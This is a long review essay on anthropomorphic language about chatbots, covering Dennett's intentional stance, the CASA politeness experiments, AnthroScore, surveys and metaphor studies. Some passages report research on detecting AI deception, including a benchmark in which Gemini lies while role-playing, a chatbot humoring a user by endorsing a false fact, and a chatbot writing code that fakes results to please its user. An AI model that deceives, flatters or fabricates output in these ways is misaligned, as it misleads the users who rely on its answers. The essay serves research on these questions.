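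The strongest objection comes from researchers at Google DeepMind who accept Dennett's approach. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) hold that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behavior by treating it as having that belief. They agree that this often works. For example, a programmer who sees that Google's Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it actually uses another will correct the prompt and get better code. But they find that the method fails when they need to know whether a model is lying.

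Predicting an agent's actions requires knowing its beliefs and goals, and inferring its beliefs from its actions requires knowing its goals. Observers can usually assume that animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate. They have no comparable list for LLMs, so they have to guess the goals and beliefs together. In a text-only conversation, they also can't catch a chatbot doing something that contradicts what it said, which would be the best evidence of a lie. If it says one thing and then the opposite, neither statement is better evidence of what it believes.

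Apparent beliefs also change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini hidden instructions saying that it was Qwen, a rival Chinese model, it kept insisting that it was Qwen, and they found it very difficult to make it say otherwise. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. In a test from a published honesty benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asked whether they were secure. It lied, but included stage directions about its posture and unflinching gaze, as though it were writing fiction. In scenarios like this one, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Qwen prompt changed the model's beliefs while the secret service prompt only set up a performance, though both prompts look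 like simple descriptions of a situation.

The leap-year conversation raises the same problem. After the chatbot apologizes and says that February 1900 had 29 days, it may believe this, or it may still believe 28 and be humoring the user. One test is to ask how many days passed between January 1 and March 1, 1900. The correct answer is 59, and an answer of 60 would suggest that the chatbot believes 29. But a chatbot intent on humoring the user would also say 60. In a new conversation the chatbot would probably answer 59, so any belief in 29 would have lasted only as long as the first conversation.

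Applying the stance to the character answers part of this objection. Marks and colleagues would say that the prompt sets the character the model plays, so a different prompt brings different beliefs. This fits Dennett's rule that someone predicting a system's behavior should attribute to it the beliefs it ought to have in its situation, because a chatbot's situation consists largely of the text it has been given. In practice, users can ask what the character has been told.

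The reply has weaknesses. Users usually cannot see a company's hidden instructions, so they have to infer the character from the conversation. Anyone can also explain away a failed prediction by saying the character must have changed. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, agreed in its reasoning, answered that this was incorrect, and then took that back. They suggest the model was trying to play a character with contradictory traits, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. This may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and Grzankowski and colleagues make the same criticism of "it's just predicting the next token". The reply also doesn't solve Smith and colleagues' main problem, because a developer who wants to know whether a system is deceiving its real user needs to know more than whether the character is a liar.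 Smith and colleagues think programs that take actions, such as coding agents, may provide better evidence, because what these programs do can contradict what they say.

### Predictive, true and good for the public

Arguments about human-like language often fail to separate the claims that it helps people predict behavior, that it is literally true, and that using it is good for the public. A person can accept any one of these claims without the others. Dennett recalls an electrician who protected his water pump using the idea that lightning "wants" to find the best way to ground and can be tricked into taking a worse one. The idea was useful, but accepting that doesn't require believing that lightning has wants.

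For complex systems, however, Dennett did connect prediction with truth. In 1971 he treated the question of real belief as separate from prediction, but by 1981 he held that a system whose behavior the stance reliably predicts is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the stance as having no metaphysical implications. That is a reasonable way to use it and suits the electrician, but it is weaker than Dennett's later position.

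Whether a chatbot has beliefs depends heavily on what counts as a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines theories on which having a belief means being disposed to act in certain ways, or being interpretable as having it. It concludes that the viable ones imply that language agents, programs that use an LLM to decide what to do, have beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks a belief also requires a particular kind of internal structure can accept that implication and still deny that language agents have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more modest position. They treat people's readiness to say that chatbots know and want things as evidence that they do, though other evidence could overturn it. They accept this kind of evidence for beliefs, desires and knowledge, which need not involve any experience, but urge much more caution about consciousness. Models learn from text full of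 people describing their experiences, which may be enough to explain why chatbots describe experiences too.

The computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio gives a current version of the blanket denial in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026). He argues that to assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and hold the speaker to. In his view, only the human in a conversation with a chatbot does this, so people project agency and understanding onto the machine, and a more capable model would not change that. As with Bender and Inie's claim, no test of behavior could refute his. He could accept every prediction in the leap-year example, because he and Dennett disagree about whether belief depends on how a system behaves or on its standing among people who can hold one another to account.

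The defenders say least about whether human-like language is good for the public. Anthropic argues that developers who refuse to reason about models in human terms will miss important behavior, but it accepts that attributing emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust and over-attachment. Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing chatbots as role-playing partly to counter anthropomorphism in public debate. Anthropic also sells the models it describes, so the critics' suspicion that companies profit from human-like language applies to it. However, the strongest objection came from Smith and colleagues, who work for a competitor that also sells chatbots.

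An engineer who says that a model "thinks" something can test the prediction this implies within minutes and drop the word if the prediction fails. Most users get less feedback, so a description that helps the engineer could mislead them. The effect may also depend on which human quality the description attributes to the chatbot. "It tends to please people" is as human-like as "it understands you", but it gives users a reason to check the chatbot's answers, while "it understands you" gives them a reason to accept them.

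## The case that people's words do not show what they believe

Some people thank a chatbot, scold it or call it "he", but say when asked that it has no mind. A third group of researchers argues that such wording is a poor guide to belief, because people talk to machines out of social habit or use whichever description suits them at the time. If so, the critics cannot assume that someone who says a chatbot "understands" has been misled. Among the defenders, Grzankowski and colleagues treat people's readiness to say that chatbots know things as evidence that chatbots do know things, but this evidence is weaker if people don't mean it literally.

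### Politeness to desktop computers

The idea is older than chatbots. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules and expectations, including gender stereotypes, to computers. Clifford Nass and his colleagues usually took an established finding about how people treat one another and repeated the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people. Their theory became known as "computers are social actors" (CASA).

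The best-known of these experiments was about politeness. People usually praise a teacher more when the teacher asks for their opinion than when somebody else does. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, looked for the same difference with a computer. They chose experienced computer users, who were unlikely to think that a computer deserved politeness. A computer tutored each participant, tested them, and then evaluated its own performance favorably. The participants then rated the computer by answering the same 21 questions on a ten-point scale, a third of them on the same machine, a third on another computer across the room, and a third on paper.

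Participants who answered on the same machine gave significantly more positive ratings. A wish to please the researchers does not easily explain this, because the researchers would read the answers either way. According to the essay *Treating things like people*, every participant in the same-machine group denied trying to spare the computer's feelings.

Nass and Moon rejected the explanation that these people believed, deep down, that the computer had feelings. They called the behavior "mindless", meaning that people followed a social rule without considering whether it applied. A machine provides enough cues to trigger the rule if it uses language, responds to what a person does and fills a human role such as tutor. Nass distinguished this from pleading with a car to start, because drivers know they are treating the car as a person and soon stop. The participants had as much time as they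 wanted to answer and did not realize they were being polite.

Studies have not reliably found that people treat machines socially. In a conceptual replication, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested the idea with a robot, and their data did not support the hypotheses. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, concluded that the theory no longer fit the machines it was based on. People may have learned over the decades how to deal with computers and stopped applying the rules they use with one another. Neither result shows how people treat LLM chatbots, which provide far more of the cues that Nass thought made people respond socially. But the results make it risky to assume that people treat every machine socially, and so to dismiss anything a chatbot user says as a reflex.

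### Switching between accounts

Recent interviews suggest that some users talk to a chatbot as if it were a person while knowing that it is a program. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university between May and September 2025 for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. One doctoral student, P20, said the chatbot could not be trusted because it was "just a mathematical framework that gives me words based on probabilities". In the same interview, P20 called it "he", thanked it, and felt bad about being rude when it misunderstood a request. P20 knew that the chatbot was a robot and did not expect politeness to improve its answers, but said "I still feel like I have to respect it."

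The researchers found a human-like view of the chatbot in 25 of the interviews and an "instrumental" view, which treats it as a tool, in 28. There were 36 participants, so at least 17 expressed both views. The researchers identified 20 who switched between them.

Viana and colleagues think people switch between accounts because each is useful for something. P20's mechanistic account kept expectations low, while the human-like one made it easier to put up with correcting the chatbot again and again. Another student, P22, whose first language is Burmese, had used ChatGPT to help write a paper in English and had to defend doing so to a group of examiners. P22 compared ChatGPT to a calculator or a statistics program. Describing it as an independent collaborator would have broken academic norms. Viana and colleagues conclude that people actively manage how they see the chatbot, which they present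 as a challenge to the CASA theory, in which social responses are automatic.

P22's choice of words does look deliberate, but other cases in the same study look more like reflexes. P11, frustrated by repeated coding errors, told the chatbot "Stop doing this", then explained that it was not human and had no consciousness, but that "sometimes you still get into that frustration". Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) argue in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* that people anthropomorphize automatically and unconsciously, even if they have advanced technical expertise. People may speak this way deliberately at some moments and automatically at others, and both accounts imply that listeners should not take the words at face value.

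The researchers' interview guide covers uses, failures, trust and what other students do, but has no question about whether a chatbot thinks or feels. Participants therefore probably volunteered remarks such as "I know that it's not human", and the questions are less likely to have suggested the idea. However, a graduate student talking to a researcher has a reason to volunteer the respectable view.

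Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, found similar mixtures when they interviewed 34 people, most of them young, about manipulative chatbot replies. In each of 11 situations, participants compared a reply that used a tactic such as exaggerated flattery with one that did not. Some thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group said that it had no inner states but described its replies in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment. Shi and colleagues do not report how many people were in each group, so the study does not show how common these mixed accounts are.

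Participants also judged who was responsible for the manipulation. When the chatbot had posed as a licensed counselor, 22 blamed the company and 8 blamed the model. When it had backed up an answer with dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. People can blame the model without seeing it as somebody who can do wrong. One participant who blamed it reasoned that "the model itself might have bias", and a simple measuring instrument can be biased too.

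### Coding the wording

Researchers have to measure people's words and beliefs separately to find out how often they differ. The simplest method is to sort the wording into categories.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) used four categories: properties of a cognizer, agency, biological metaphors and properties of a communicator. Inie, Zukerman and Bender later kept these four among their eight.

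Inie and colleagues decided what counts as a cognizer using FrameNet, a database that groups words by the kind of situation they describe and lists the roles in each situation. "Imagine", for example, belongs to a situation called Awareness, which includes a role for the one who is aware. A sentence that puts a computer system in that role anthropomorphizes the system. They admit that their categories overlap. A computer that "decides" is both a cognizer and an agent, and one that "sees" is both biological and cognitive.

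One of the students Viana and colleagues interviewed, P33, had found that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, because the chatbot had written a function that produced "what it knew I wanted to like see". Under such a scheme, a coder would correctly file this under properties of a cognizer. But P33 was explaining a fault in some code, and may have meant only that the made-up results matched the request. Coding measures what Inie and colleagues call "anthropomorphization", a writer's choice of human-like words. They use "anthropomorphism" for what happens in the mind of someone who attributes human qualities to the system.

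Other researchers have coded what chatbots say about themselves. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 395 replies from 50 sources, including news articles, research papers and social media posts. They identified 19 types of expression that might make a system seem human, such as expressions of emotion, vulnerability, friendship with the user, and a right to privacy. They also proposed five broader questions for readers, about whether the text suggests inner states, a social position, a body or material existence, autonomy, or communication skills.

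The taxonomy is useful for describing anthropomorphism by design, but it provides little evidence of what users believe. DeVrio and colleagues chose replies that somebody had already called human-like or harmful, and they interpreted them generously, counting even "maybe" and "try" because these words suggest that the system is aware of its limits. The same words could also warn users that an answer may be wrong. DeVrio and colleagues stress that anthropomorphism is a perception, so readers of the same reply may differ.

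They also cite a study of news websites that separated "anthropomorphism of convenience", in which writers use human terms to avoid technical ones, from the genuine projection of thought and feeling onto a machine. That distinction matters here, but a coder who has only the text must guess what the writer believed to make it, and so cannot use the result as evidence of that belief.

### AnthroScore

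Coding by hand is slow, and Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, automated it with a method borrowed from research on dehumanizing language. English speakers generally use "he" or "she" for people and "it" for things. The method removes the name of the AI from a sentence and has RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, estimate how well each pronoun fits the gap. For a single sentence, the score is

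A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

where P(he or she) is the probability of "he" plus that of "she", and the logarithm is the natural one. If the score is 0, a human pronoun and "it" are equally likely. A positive score means that a human pronoun is likelier, and a negative score means that "it" is likelier. To turn a score back into a ratio, one raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of the score.

The probabilities in the following examples are invented for illustration.

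| Sentence | P(he or she) | P(it) | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI is a teacher" | 0.12 | 0.03 | 4 | 1.39 |
| "AI is a library" | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −3.91 |

RoBERTa gives a human pronoun four times the probability of "it" in "___ is a teacher", and "it" fifty times the probability of a human pronoun in "___ is a library". The probabilities of other words, such as "this" or "Maria", do not affect the score. A sentence in which a human pronoun had a probability of 0.0004 and "it" had 0.0001 would therefore score 1.39, the same as the teacher sentence, although both would be very unlikely there.

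Results depend on how researchers combine the scores of individual sentences. Cheng and colleagues average them, as does *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of public discussion of LLMs in health. Ibrahim and Cheng instead count a text as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scores above 0. A text consisting of the two sentences in the table would average −1.26, on the "it" side, but would count as anthropomorphic under Ibrahim and Cheng's rule.

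Under that second rule, Ibrahim and Cheng found anthropomorphic wording in 34% of computer science abstracts from January 2023 and 40% of those from December 2024. Among abstracts that mentioned LLMs, the share rose from just over 40% to 48%. These researchers know how such systems work, so their wording is weak evidence that nearly half of them see a mind in an LLM, and Ibrahim and Cheng do not draw that conclusion. They argue that the wording reflects assumptions that influence research, such as that a model should work through problems in human language, and that these assumptions may keep researchers from trying other methods. Human-like wording could therefore matter even if researchers don't mean it literally.

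Cheng and colleagues checked the score against human judgment. Two of them labeled 400 sentences as anthropomorphic or not, without seeing the scores. After two rounds they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Sentences they had labeled anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. This is good evidence that the score picks out human-like wording, but in this check they did not ask the writers what they believed.

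One high-scoring example is a news sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think" and sometimes make things up. It scores highly because people are the usual subjects of "think" and "make things up", although its writer is denying that the models are like people. A figure of speech can also raise a score. Someone who calls AI a teacher may mean only that they have learned a lot from it, as they might from a bad experience.

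Pronouns are not a perfect guide to belief either. P20 learned English as a foreign language and may have said "he" out of grammatical habit rather than respect, since in some languages, such as Spanish, every noun is masculine or feminine. Viana and colleagues found a human-like view in 12 of the 15 students who had learned English as a foreign language and in 13 of the 21 native speakers. The groups are too small to show that the difference is real or that grammar explains it, but researchers who count pronouns in an international sample should check whether first language affects pronoun choice. Cheng and colleagues limit their claims to English.

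### Rating mental capacities

Researchers can also ask people directly what they believe. *Mind-Reading Machines* (2024), a paper on reactions to robots that seem to have minds, traces the usual approach to a 2007 study by Gray and colleagues, who asked participants to what extent various people, animals, God and a robot had different mental capacities. Based on the answers, the capacities fell into two groups, called agency, which covers thinking and acting, such as planning and self-control, and experience, which covers feelings such as hunger, fear and pain.

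The groups come from factor analysis, a technique for finding ratings that rise and fall together. It treats each rating as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus an error:

rating of a capacity = (*a* × agency) + (*b* × experience) + error

A computer looks for the weights *a* and *b*, called loadings, that best reproduce the correlations between the ratings. Suppose that "can feel pain" has a loading of 0.8 on experience, "can feel fear" has a loading of 0.7 on experience, and both have a loading of zero on agency. If the ratings are on a standard scale and the two factors are uncorrelated, pain and fear should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If "can make plans" depends only on agency, its correlation with pain should be about zero. When the real correlations are close to these predictions, two factors summarize a long list of capacities well. Researchers choose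 the names for the factors the computer finds, so McDermott's warning about wishful names applies here too.

These scales can show that somebody attributes planning to a chatbot but not pain. A count of human-like words would mix the two, and a single question such as "Does it have a mind?" would require one answer for both. The scales also suit McCarthy's advice to ascribe mental qualities one at a time.

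Rating scales have a weakness that coding people's words does not. A question such as "How much does this chatbot intend to help you, from 1 to 7?" suggests that the chatbot has some amount of intention to rate. People who had never considered the matter may choose 3 to be cooperative, and researchers would record a weak belief that did not exist before they asked. Someone who gives "remembers" a 6 may be thinking of the notes that the company stores about users, which is accurate and has nothing to do with a mind. Most importantly, the words in the questions have the same double meanings as they do in conversation. A person who says "it understands me" figuratively may also be speaking figuratively when they give "understands" a high rating, and the researcher would wrongly count the two as independent evidence.

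The two factors also come from comparisons between very different beings. Ratings of a single chatbot may vary for other reasons, such as some people giving higher ratings in general, so researchers need to check that the same factors appear in those ratings before using the factors to interpret them.

### Watching what people do

Behavior is a third source of evidence, and Nass and colleagues showed how it can differ from what people report. A user who types "please", apologizes for a long question, or hesitates to delete a conversation does not necessarily believe the chatbot has feelings. Many people probably type "please" out of habit from writing to other people. They may also think that polite requests get better answers, which is a belief about how the program works.

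Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes experiments by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues, who found that people anthropomorphized objects more when the objects behaved unpredictably. Brain scans taken while they did so showed activity in the same areas that people use to work out what others are thinking. Epley concludes that seeing a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor". This counts against the idea that human-like descriptions are only a manner of speaking, but it does not show that people believe them. Readers presumably use the same parts of the brain to work out what a character in a novel is planning, without believing that the character exists.

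Behavior is better evidence of belief when different beliefs would lead to different actions. In the *Mata* example, Ruth asked the chatbot whether the citation was real, while Omar looked it up. In the study by Viana and colleagues, 31 of the 36 students checked answers against sources other than an LLM, so at least 20 of the 25 who expressed a human-like view did so. However, careful people also check what a colleague tells them, so the checking shows only that the students thought the chatbot could be wrong.

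A better test would use a fact about the system that matters to only one of the accounts. Suppose a user has insulted a chatbot and later opens a new conversation, knowing that the program keeps nothing from the old one. If the user apologizes, that would suggest they think of the chatbot as someone who still feels hurt. A user who goes on to the next question was probably just venting earlier.

### A real gap, or noise?

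A skeptic could say that measures disagree because each of them is inaccurate. Every measure contains some error, which lowers the correlation between them even if the beliefs behind them are identical. Researchers describe a measure's accuracy in this sense by its reliability, for example the correlation between its results on two occasions. The expected correlation between two measures is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

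Suppose that a coding of people's language has a reliability of 0.6 and a set of belief ratings has a reliability of 0.5. Even if people's words matched their beliefs perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.55, so a researcher who found 0.5 would be wrong to conclude that words do not show beliefs. If the observed correlation were 0.2, the true one would be about 0.37, and measurement error alone would not explain the mismatch between words and beliefs.

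Nobody can make this calculation for the interview studies. Viana and colleagues report no figure for how often their coders agreed, because the coders settled disagreements by discussion. This is a normal way to analyze interviews, but some of the 20 cases of switching could reflect how the coders read ambiguous remarks. Norman's finding that mental models are unstable is another reason for caution, since a person may say different things at different times because their belief has changed.

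The noise objection works less well for people who notice the contradiction themselves. P20 expressed both views in one interview, sometimes within moments of each other, and described the conflict between them, which measurement error would not produce. It is still unclear which view P20 really holds. People who hold the third position usually take the denial as sincere and the politeness as habit. But the participants in the politeness experiment sincerely denied doing something that their ratings showed they had done, so a sincere denial can be wrong. Someone might also deny that a chatbot has feelings because they would be embarrassed to say otherwise.

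To show a real gap between people's words and their beliefs, a study would have to measure wording, ratings and behavior in the same people, for the same chatbot, and take each measure twice to estimate its reliability. At least two coders would need to classify the wording independently. The study would also need several hundred participants. With 36 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with anything from about −0.03 to 0.57, a range that includes both no relationship and the 0.55 that measurement error alone could produce. With 400 people, the range would be about 0.21 to 0.39, which excludes both.

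Participants should describe and rate other things besides the chatbot, such as a car, a dog and a colleague. Someone who says that the car "doesn't want to start" and the chatbot "doesn't want to answer", but gives both the lowest rating for desire, is probably speaking figuratively in both cases. If the same person rates the chatbot well above the car, the wording about the chatbot probably reflects some belief.

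The researchers should also ask people about their own sentences. After P20 says "he", an interviewer could ask whether P20 would say the same of a calculator. The rating scales should include the answer "this question makes no sense". Half the participants should complete the scales before the conversation and half after, to show whether the questions change how people talk. To find out whether embarrassment produces the denials, some participants could answer anonymously and others face to face. If people are much more willing to attribute feelings to a chatbot when nobody can identify them, the denials are less trustworthy than the third position assumes.

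Tests of what people believe should use behavior that takes effort, because saying "please" takes almost none and proves little. Participants could choose between asking the chatbot whether its own citation is genuine, which takes seconds, and spending several minutes checking it in a database. To test whether people talk about chatbots in human-like terms automatically or by choice, researchers could have some participants remember a long number while they talk to the chatbot. If human-like talk is automatic, as Nass and Moon and Ibrahim and Cheng suggest, it should persist or increase when people have little attention to spare. If people choose their account to suit the occasion, as Viana and colleagues argue, distracted participants should be worse at matching their account to the occasion.

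## What people say happens inside a chatbot

People's explanations of how chatbots work depend a lot on how researchers ask. When given a list of explanations, people mostly pick a mechanical one, but most users also say their chatbot acts as if it understands them, at least a little.

### Four explanations to choose from

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyzes the answers about chatbots from the full dataset, which they released. Most respondents knew what chatbots are for, with 86% saying that they write and answer questions with text, but far fewer knew what a chatbot is doing when it replies. The pollsters offered four explanations, and the table shows how well each one fits a chatbot with and without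 web search.

| Explanation | Share choosing it | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% | wrong | partly right |
| "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% | right | right but incomplete |
| following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | wrong | wrong |
| a human in the background writes each answer | 6% | wrong | wrong |

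The most popular explanation, that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, is mechanistic because it doesn't mention thoughts or wishes, but it is wrong for a chatbot that works from its weights alone. In the *Mata* case, it would have been more dangerous than Ruth's idea that the chatbot was bluffing. Someone who imagines a database would assume that the decision came from a record and see no reason to check it, while Ruth at least suspects that the citation is invented.

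The script explanation is also mechanistic. It accurately describes ELIZA and many customer-service bots, so some people who chose it may have been thinking of older programs they had used.

The four shares add up to 100%, which suggests that people could not answer "don't know", although 42% of them had never used a chatbot. Some must have guessed. If people with no idea chose at random, they would add the same amount to every option. Only 6% chose the human writer, so random guesses could account for at most 6 points of any share. If other people ruled out the human writer and guessed among the remaining three, guesses could account for up to 21 points of each of those shares, because 21% chose the script. In that extreme case, only 7% of respondents would have chosen word prediction without guessing, and 24% would have chosen the database. The database explanation would still be well ahead,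 but the poll is weak evidence that as many as 28% of Americans know that chatbots predict words.

Regular users gave almost the same answers as everyone else: 44% chose the database and 27% chose prediction. They have had plenty of chances to watch a chatbot, but retrieving an answer and composing one usually look much the same from the outside.

Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% of respondents chose the best answer, that the systems "read huge amounts of text". Frequent users and college graduates did better than others. A third thought programmers had written down rules for writing, a belief more common among older people. Another 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Mishra counts this as wrong, but it is partly true, since developers do train models on sample answers after the main training.

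The pollsters also asked what it means for an AI to hallucinate. About half (51%) knew that it means making things up, while 21% thought "the AI creates images in its mind" and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed the system. The 21% who chose the mental images answer give some support to LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni's objection that the word implies perception, although a person who had never heard the term might have guessed that answer from the word's everyday meaning.

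Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot draws its answers from a database trust it too much, because they assume the facts have already been verified. This is plausible, but Mishra reports no figures comparing trust among people who chose different explanations.

### When looking things up is the right answer

By August 2025 ChatGPT could search the web and list its sources, so someone who had just watched it do this had good reason to choose "looking up". They would still be wrong about the "exact answer", because the model writes new text based on the pages the software fetches, and that text can misstate what the pages say. Someone who chose word prediction would be marked correct, even though that explanation leaves out the search, which may affect the answer's reliability more than anything else.

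In an experiment described in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen and colleagues explained to some participants how LLMs work, then asked a similar question about how LLMs generate text. The intended answer was clearly "By repeatedly predicting the next most likely word", and one of the alternatives was "By using search engines". The question is fair if it is about the model, because an LLM produces text without a search engine. But many people know only the whole product, and for them "ChatGPT" includes search.

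Another question in the same test asked how LLMs typically select the next word. One option was always taking the most probable word, and another was choosing among several probable words, which is how chatbots usually work. A participant who knew this could reasonably hesitate over "the next most likely word" in the other question.

Pollsters could avoid some of these problems by specifying a chatbot with web search switched off, or by letting people choose more than one explanation. They could also ask what people expect a chatbot to do, for example whether it might recommend a book that does not exist. The answers would show whether people understand the system well enough to expect such mistakes, even if they describe it badly.

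### Twelve thousand metaphors

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, let people answer in their own words. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They recruited about 1,000 a month, except for four months missed because of technical problems. Their samples closely matched the American population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. Participants read the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". The researchers told participants that accuracy did not matter, blocked pasting, and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. They ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors.

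To sort the metaphors, Cheng and colleagues used a program that turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that metaphors with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second program grouped metaphors with similar embeddings into 50 clusters. The researchers then discussed the clusters, merged them into 20 and named them. For example, they combined a cluster about chefs mixing ingredients with one about stringing ideas together, and called the result "synthesizer".

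The most common clusters were tool and brain (10% each), followed by search engine (9%), assistant and robot (8% each), computer (7%) and library (5%). Smaller clusters included child (4%), teacher (3%), friend (2%) and god (1%). The smallest was thief, with 57 people (0.5%), who mostly objected that AI takes other people's work.

About 14% of the metaphors compare AI to a search engine or a library, while 45% of poll respondents chose the database. The two results are compatible because a metaphor does not have to describe a mechanism, and someone who compares AI to an assistant may also think that the assistant looks things up. One participant in the search engine cluster wrote that AI was "like if google pretended to be a human". None of the 20 clusters is about predicting text, although one participant called AI "a computer predicting the next word". This suggests that few people think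 of prediction first when they are not choosing from a list.

The question was about AI in general, so people may have had something other than a chatbot in mind. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, named by about three in ten, while 8% named robots or science fiction and 3% named search engines. The share naming chatbots was probably no higher when Cheng and colleagues began their study, since fewer people had heard of chatbots then.

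Cheng and colleagues scored how human-like each metaphor was with AnthroScore, the pronoun method that Cheng had helped develop, and counted a metaphor as human-like if "he" or "she" fitted better than "it". They also scored warmth and competence, two qualities by which people commonly judge one another. To measure warmth, they averaged the embeddings of many words that people associate with warmth and subtracted the average for words associated with coldness. This gives a direction that runs from cold to warm:

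warmth of a metaphor = cos(metaphor's embedding, average of warm words − average of cold words)

The cosine is close to 1 if the metaphor points in the same direction as the warm words and negative if it points the other way. Cheng and colleagues calculated competence the same way.

The scores can be wrong about individual answers. Among the researchers' examples, "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" have positive warmth scores, while "Like an imaginary friend" was scored as cold. These errors matter less in an average over a thousand people, provided they don't become more or less common over time.

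The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period, and average warmth rose by 41%. Comparisons to a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, and comparisons to a computer, search engine or mirror became rarer. Perceived competence fell by 8%, although the models were improving. Each trend is based on only 12 monthly values, so its correlation with time must be above about 0.58, or below −0.58, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation for human-likeness was 0.80, well above this threshold. Those for warmth (0.62) and competence (−0.60) were only just significant, so the size of those changes is less certain.

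Different people answered each month, so the researchers could not see anybody change their mind. The data end in August 2024, before ChatGPT had its own search feature and before models that write out long reasoning became common. The trend may not have continued, since Chen and colleagues found that people rated LLMs' cognitive abilities lower in 2025 than in 2024.

### Metaphors and trust

After giving a metaphor, the participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and five about their willingness to use it. Cheng and colleagues then tested how well the metaphors predicted these answers. They added information in three steps and each time calculated the share of the variation in trust that it explained:

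share explained = 1 − (variation left over after prediction ÷ total variation)

Age, gender, race, the date and how often a person used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor clusters explained another 3%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained another 6%. Together, these variables explained 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to use AI.

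Suppose that trust is scored from 0 to 100 and that people typically differ from the average by 20 points. A researcher who knew only someone's demographic details and frequency of use would typically mispredict their trust by 20 × √0.88, or about 18.8 points. Adding the metaphor information would reduce the typical error to 20 × √0.79, or about 17.8 points. This improvement is modest, as one would expect from a single sentence.

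How often people used AI was the strongest predictor of trust and willingness to use it. Warmth and competence were the next strongest, and they predicted trust about as well as frequency of use did. Human-likeness was also associated with higher trust, but more weakly. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than others did, while people who compared it to a thief trusted it much less, even though "thief" is as human-like a metaphor as "friend". The library metaphor is not human-like, but it scored high on warmth and competence.

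Groups that gave more human-like metaphors for AI did not always trust it more. Women and non-binary participants gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Older participants and participants of color gave more human-like metaphors and trusted it more. Cheng and colleagues infer that the groups who give more human-like metaphors are at greater risk of relying on AI too much, which does not fit well with women's lower trust.

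Cheng and colleagues warn that their data cannot show causation. People who already like AI may choose more favourable metaphors, and giving the metaphor first may have influenced participants' answers about trust. They still suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate way to think of AI than "genie" or "god", but that depends on the tool. One participant compared AI to "a very smart scientific calculator with access to the internet". This is a modest, mechanical description, but people do not usually check a calculator's answers.

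### Interviews, focus groups and drawings

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, held focus groups that showed how laypeople form their ideas about chatbots, which polls and metaphors reveal little about. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and compared chatbots with familiar objects. The resulting folk theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what it is like and what to expect of it, and they influenced how people used it. Interpreting terms can easily mislead people. "Machine learning", for example, sounds as though the chatbot learns from each conversation, although its weights stay fixed while people use it.

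The 16 people Degachi and colleagues interviewed had more technical knowledge than most, rating it at about 8 out of 10 on average, but 11 of them could not clearly explain how the data, the model and their own question combined to produce an answer. One participant said in the same interview that the chatbot "calculates the possibility of the appearance of [the] next word" and that it "finds some corresponding resources in this database". The pollsters would have marked the first account right and the second wrong. Lin notes that researchers and policymakers, as well as lay users, can hold informal and technical accounts at the same time, as this participant did.

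The database account was also partly true in this study, because the researchers had built their chatbots to search the web through Google and pass the results to the model. Three of the four interfaces listed the sources, but most participants did not infer from the list that the chatbot had searched the web. Some did not know what the links were for, because they had seen other chatbots invent links or add sources after writing the answer. Two participants worked out that the chatbot had searched the web, but only after the interface also displayed the search query.

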